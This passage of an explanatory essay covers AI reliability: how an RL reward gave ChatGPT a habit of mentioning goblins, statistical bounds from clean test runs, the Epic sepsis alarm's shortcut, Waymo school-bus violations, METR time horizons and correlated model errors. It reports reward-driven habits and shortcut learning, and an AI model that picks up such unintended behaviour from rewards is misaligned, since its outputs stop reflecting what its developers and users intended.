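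A large network uses most of the same weights to write a sentence with or without the Nerdy prompt, so much of the change could end up in $b$. Adding 1.1 to $b$ roughly triples the rate of a rare word in both settings. If the rate of "goblin" had been 78 per 100,000 in Nerdy answers and 1 per 100,000 in other answers, the new rates would be about 234 and 3.

OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

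The conclusion is plausible, but two rates that rise together could also have a common cause. Another reward or a new batch of training text might have raised $b$ directly. The audit makes another reward a less likely cause, since the Nerdy one stood out. A firmer test would be to train two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare their ordinary answers. OpenAI does not report such an experiment.

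### Model answers as training data

The habit could also pass from one round of training to the next when developers reuse a model's answers for supervised fine-tuning. If reinforcement learning has made the word "goblin" more common in those answers, a model trained on them will use it more readily, including in the answers it generates for the next round.

The size of the effect depends on how strongly the reward favours the word. Suppose that a share $m$ of the fine-tuning examples comes from the previous model and the rest from people, who use "goblin" at a rate $h$. Suppose also that rewards make the word $k$ times as common in the saved answers as in the model's earlier output. If each new model copies the rate in its examples, then

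$$g_{t+1} = (1-m)\,h + m\,k\,g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the rate in round $t$. Take $m$ = 0.5 and a starting rate of 1 goblin per 10,000 answers for both people and the model. Without any reward for goblins, $k$ is 1 and the rate stays at 1, so reusing answers does not by itself increase the habit. If $k$ is 3, the rate goes to 2, then 3.5, then 5.75.

The same calculation shows why removing the reward may not be enough. With $k$ back at 1, the rate falls from 5.75 to about 3.4, 2.2 and 1.6 over the next three rounds. The old answers sustain part of the habit until the developer filters them out or dilutes them with human examples.

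The evidence for this loop in ChatGPT is weaker than the evidence for the reward. OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become similar habits, while most mentions of frogs were relevant. But OpenAI does not say how many of these examples there were or how many of them a model had written. It measured the mention rates and the reward scores, but it only inferred that the reused answers made the habit stronger, and it does not estimate by how much.

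### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4's answers dropped. If former Nerdy users then saw the word "goblin" as often as everyone else, its total use would have fallen by about two-thirds. Retiring the personality removed the prompt that triggered most of the goblin mentions but did not change the model's weights.

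For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out examples containing them. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. This is the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt, though counts from live conversations also vary with what users ask about. The habit also appeared in a drawing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text characters, and the result, shown in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, looks more like a goblin.

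Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed its habit of mentioning goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless the user's request clearly called for it. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) quotes a report that the ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions. GPT-5.5 had not received OpenAI's repairs to the training from the start, although the headline suggests that those repairs had failed. The instruction discourages the words but does not remove the underlying habit. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to delete the ban and see goblins mentioned again.

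The habit therefore recurred in one model after OpenAI retired the personality, but it is unclear whether it recurred in later ones. OpenAI does not appear to have published a similar count for GPT-6 or GPT-6.2, and the lack of prominent complaints is weak evidence that the training repairs worked. A hidden instruction could also prevent complaints by suppressing the habit, especially in a model that follows instructions well. On a set of difficult prompts, GPT-6.2 followed the instructions 78.1% of the time and GPT-6 62.5%, according to OpenAI figures reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT*. To find out whether the tendency remains, a tester would have to remove any such instruction and count creature words.

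Outsiders could count goblins in ChatGPT's answers and read the ban in Codex's published code. But the explanation of where the goblins came from rests on OpenAI's own investigation, because outsiders could not search the fine-tuning data, score answers with the Nerdy reward or repeat the training without it. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, could compare warm and cold versions of a model because they had made both.

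## How reliable deployed systems are, and how that can be known

OpenAI could trace the source of ChatGPT's goblins because it had the reward signals and the training data. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program has neither, so it has to judge the program by its behavior. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as a model's capacity to perform its intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly, especially under conditions such as distribution shift. Successful tests are evidence of reliability, but they are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

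### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, and a tester tries it $n$ times under the same conditions. If the tests are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean run, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is the solution of

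$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million takes about three million clean tests.

Test prompts are often less independent than they seem. A tester who writes 30 questions and rewords each one about 33 times has roughly 1,000 prompts, but a model may handle every version of a question the same way. In the worst case, the prompts amount to only 30 independent tests, and the bound on the failure rate is about 10%. Developers also tend to fix the failures found in a test and then rerun the same test. A clean second run shows that the fixes worked on those cases, but the bound applies only to tests on new cases.

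The bound also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. If a share $s$ of uses falls outside the tested conditions, the system could fail on all of them, and the most that a clean run guarantees is a failure rate below

$$(1-s)\,\frac{3}{n} + s$$

If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure but 1% of its uses fall outside the tested conditions, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 13,000 per million uses. More tests of the same kind can't bring that bound below 10,000, because they don't cover the other 1%. An attacker raises the failure rate by choosing inputs from the untested conditions, as the ring attackers did against KataGo.

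### A hospital alarm outside its developer's data

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold hundreds of hospitals an alarm that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the alarm. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

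Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the alarm missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It went off in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis. Overall accuracy would have been a poor measure here, because by these figures a rule that never raised an alert would have been right for 93% of stays, compared with about 80% for the alarm.

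In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) later found signs of a shortcut. The alarm did no better than chance once they excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. It seems to have picked up the doctors' suspicions from the records, much as an X-ray model can detect a collapsed lung by the chest tube that treats it. Epic has since revised the alarm, so these results apply to an older version. They still illustrate why a hospital should test a program on its own patients and count only the predictions that come early enough to be useful.

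### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Waymo's driverless taxis had trouble with this rule in the autumn of 2025. In October, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out. According to Waymo's account of the fault in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), a car might slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on.

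The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded violations with cameras mounted on its buses. On 5 November, Waymo assured the district in a letter that software updates were in place. Five more violations followed, according to a district complaint quoted in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. Waymo updated the software again on 17 November and said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. On 10 December it notified NHTSA of a recall of 3,067 vehicles, which consisted of another software update.

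The district had counted at least 19 violations by early December. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports a total of 24 by 20 January, and Education Week (2026) reports 23. That is four or five more in about six weeks, including the Christmas holidays. The problem persisted even after Waymo tested its software in December on the district's own buses, in the city where the violations occurred.

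The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes one of the January cases in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, a bus stopped to pick up children on a road with two lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt.

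To a bystander, this would look the same as the fault Waymo had described, because the car stopped and then drove on. But here the software had stopped correctly, and a person gave the wrong answer. A count of violations doesn't show which of the two happened. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause for this or the other incidents when it published the report in March, so it would be premature to say whether the software repair had worked.

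Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally that morning. Waymo's claim to do better than human drivers could therefore be true even though violations continued. Testing that claim would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered, and the same figures for human drivers on the same roads. Neither the recall nor the district's count includes these figures.

A large fleet also makes a low failure rate easier to notice. Suppose each of the 3,067 cars meets a stopped school bus once a week. Waymo could have tested 1,000 such encounters without a failure, and the true rate could still be high enough to produce nine illegal passes a week.

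### Succeeding sometimes and succeeding dependably

The most widely cited measure of progress in language models that write software comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

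To calculate it, METR fits a curve to a model's results on more than a hundred tasks. If $h$ is the 50% horizon and $t$ is the time a person needs, the curve gives the odds of success as

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{b}$$

where $b$ measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the odds are 1. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, so it occurs at a shorter task length, and the smaller $b$ is, the wider the gap.

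METR's first time horizon estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply that $b$ is about 0.58 and that the model would fail about one in twelve five-minute tasks. At 99% success, the curve gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but this is too far from the measured points to take literally. METR publishes no 99% figure because, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the measurement would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Because the trends at 50% and 80% are similar, METR expects the true horizon at higher reliability to follow a similar trend.

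High reliability per task matters most when one task depends on another. A job of ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, succeeds 11% of the time if nobody catches the errors along the way. For the whole job to succeed 90% of the time, each step needs a success rate of about 99%.

A 50% success rate can also mean different things. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, a user who can recognise failures and retries each failed task once would raise the success rate from 50% to 58%. Further retries could not raise it above 67%. If every attempt at every task instead had an independent 50% chance of success, one retry would raise the rate to 75%. A user who learns which tasks GPT-5 always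 completes can get much better results than the average suggests, but METR usually runs each task only six times, and six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

The newest models exceed the range that METR's test can measure reliably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the same model at about 4 hours on the 80% chart. In November, METR's staff published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some capabilities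 continued to improve exponentially. But when models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

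METR cautions that its tasks are tidier than most paid work because they are self-contained and a program can check the results. The people who set the times were also new to each task, so a specialist who already knew the project would usually be faster. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

Companies have begun to publish results on how AI systems perform in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) completed its researchers' tasks on their own.

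| Research task at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they delegated as the agents improved. The agents improved more than the table suggests if staff began to delegate harder work, and less if staff learned to avoid tasks the agents fail.

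Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Mythos Preview's 4 hours on METR's chart is 15 to 27 times as long. Some of that gap comes from how task time is measured, since Naam notes that a specialist may need as little as a tenth of the time METR assigns to a task. Even a tenfold difference would not close the gap, so the messiness of real work probably accounts for some of it too. A company's own records are a better guide to what it can delegate than either figure.

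### When many products share a flaw

Using several products protects against failure only if they fail on different cases. Suppose two chatbots each answer 5% of questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of questions, and a company that uses the second to check the first could catch 95% of its mistakes. Now suppose both chatbots were adapted from the same pretrained model, and a flaw inherited from that model makes both give wrong answers to the same 4% of questions. If each still has a total error rate of 5%, the check could catch only about a fifth of the first chatbot's mistakes.

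This can happen through inherited biases, like those of the fine-tuned image classifiers, but models with different origins also make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

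Some of this agreement may be caused by the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every model that answers correctly will appear to make the same mistake, and this would affect the most accurate models most. Questions with one especially plausible wrong answer would also lead models to make the same mistake. But such questions also occur in ordinary use, so a company can't assume that a second model will catch the first one's errors. It would have to measure how often the second model is right when the first is wrong.

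One advantage of a shared flaw is that finding it in one product is a warning about the others. Buyers can use that warning only if they know which source model each product was built on.

### Checks before and during use

Testing a model at an outside site, as Wong and colleagues did, removes the advantage it gets from its developer's own data. The test may still miss a shortcut that works at both sites, as DeGrave and colleagues found with X-rays, and the result may not hold once the patients or equipment change.

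Breaking results down by subgroup can reveal failures that an average hides. A system can be 99% accurate overall and still fail every time for a group that makes up 1% of its users. But small groups provide little data. A test with 10,000 cases would include only about 100 from a group that size, and even if all 100 succeeded, the group's failure rate could still be 3%. Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will seem to have a problem when none does. Developers can use new data to recheck a group that seems to have a problem. Subgroup analysis is also limited to characteristics that someone recorded.

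Adding or removing a suspected feature gives clearer evidence of cause, as it did with the copyright tags on the PASCAL horse images, but someone has to suspect the feature first. Stress tests need less foresight because they change many things at once, such as lighting, wording or image quality. They can also reveal differences between models that score the same on the ordinary test, as they did with the 50 copies of ResNet-50. But passing a stress test shows only that the system handles the changes the tester thought of.

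Every round of fine-tuning produces a different model, so strictly speaking, tests passed by the earlier model don't count towards the new one's record. Repeating only the tests for the trained topic isn't enough, because the models fine-tuned on insecure code changed their answers to questions unrelated to programming. A developer can save effort by keeping a fixed set of tests on unrelated subjects to detect sudden changes, along with fresh cases to estimate the failure rate.

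Monitoring a system during use solves the problem of unrealistic test conditions, but it works only if somebody can tell when the system has failed. Austin's buses had cameras that recorded each violation, and the district, not Waymo, controlled them. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings were a much poorer monitor of flattery, because the flattered users gave the ratings. Monitoring also finds a failure only after it has affected someone, which may be acceptable for a bad film recommendation but not for a missed case of sepsis.

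Developers can also have the system hand difficult cases to a person. The benefit depends on how often it does so and how reliable the person is. Suppose a car's software would make the wrong decision at 1% of stopped buses, and that it asks for help at 20% of them, including every one it would have got wrong. If the remote assistants answer wrongly 5% of the time, the overall failure rate is

$$0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.01$$

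which is the same 1% as before. The assistants correct nearly all the software's mistakes but introduce as many new ones in cases that it would have handled correctly. Asking for help at only 5% of buses would cut the failure rate to 0.25%, provided that those still included all the difficult ones.

A simple rule can replace the person in some cases. A car could be programmed never to pass a bus with an extended stop arm, whatever a remote assistant answers. That rule would have prevented the violation of 12 January if the software had detected the arm. But unlike the rule that fixed KataGo's passing, it depends on a learned system to recognise when it applies. The car could still pass the bus if that system missed the arm, and it could block the road if the system mistook something else for a stop arm.

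### When a good average is enough

None of these checks can prove that a system never fails, but people also make mistakes, and a system only has to do better than the available alternative. The average performance of many systems is improving fast. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, reported fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in the same areas. A software repair also reaches every car in a fleet, whereas human drivers each have to learn separately to stop for a bus.

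That argument is strongest for failures that happen often enough to count. On American roads, 1.2 to 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven. Even if a fleet had driven 56.7 million miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate would be 5.3 per 100 million miles, about four times the human rate. A record of that length can show that driverless cars have fewer ordinary injury crashes than human drivers, but not whether they have fewer fatal ones.

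The average is also a good guide when errors do little harm and users can spot them, as when a programmer runs a short piece of code and it fails, but it is a poor guide when one rare error can cost more than all the routine savings. Suppose a clerk misfiles 3% of a company's invoices and each mistake costs $20 to correct, or $0.60 per invoice on average. A program misfiles 1%, which costs $0.20 per invoice. But once in 100,000 invoices, the program also pays $100,000 to a fraudster whom the clerk would have recognised. That adds $1 per invoice, so the program's errors cost twice as much as the clerk's.

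A trial on 10,000 invoices would probably lead the company to choose the program anyway. The trial would have a 90% chance of producing no fraudulent payments, and the program would appear to make a third as many mistakes as the clerk. To show with 95% confidence that fraudulent payments happen less than once in 100,000 invoices, the company would need to test about 300,000 invoices without seeing one. Requiring a person to approve every payment above $10,000 would limit the loss without a longer trial, if the person actually checks.
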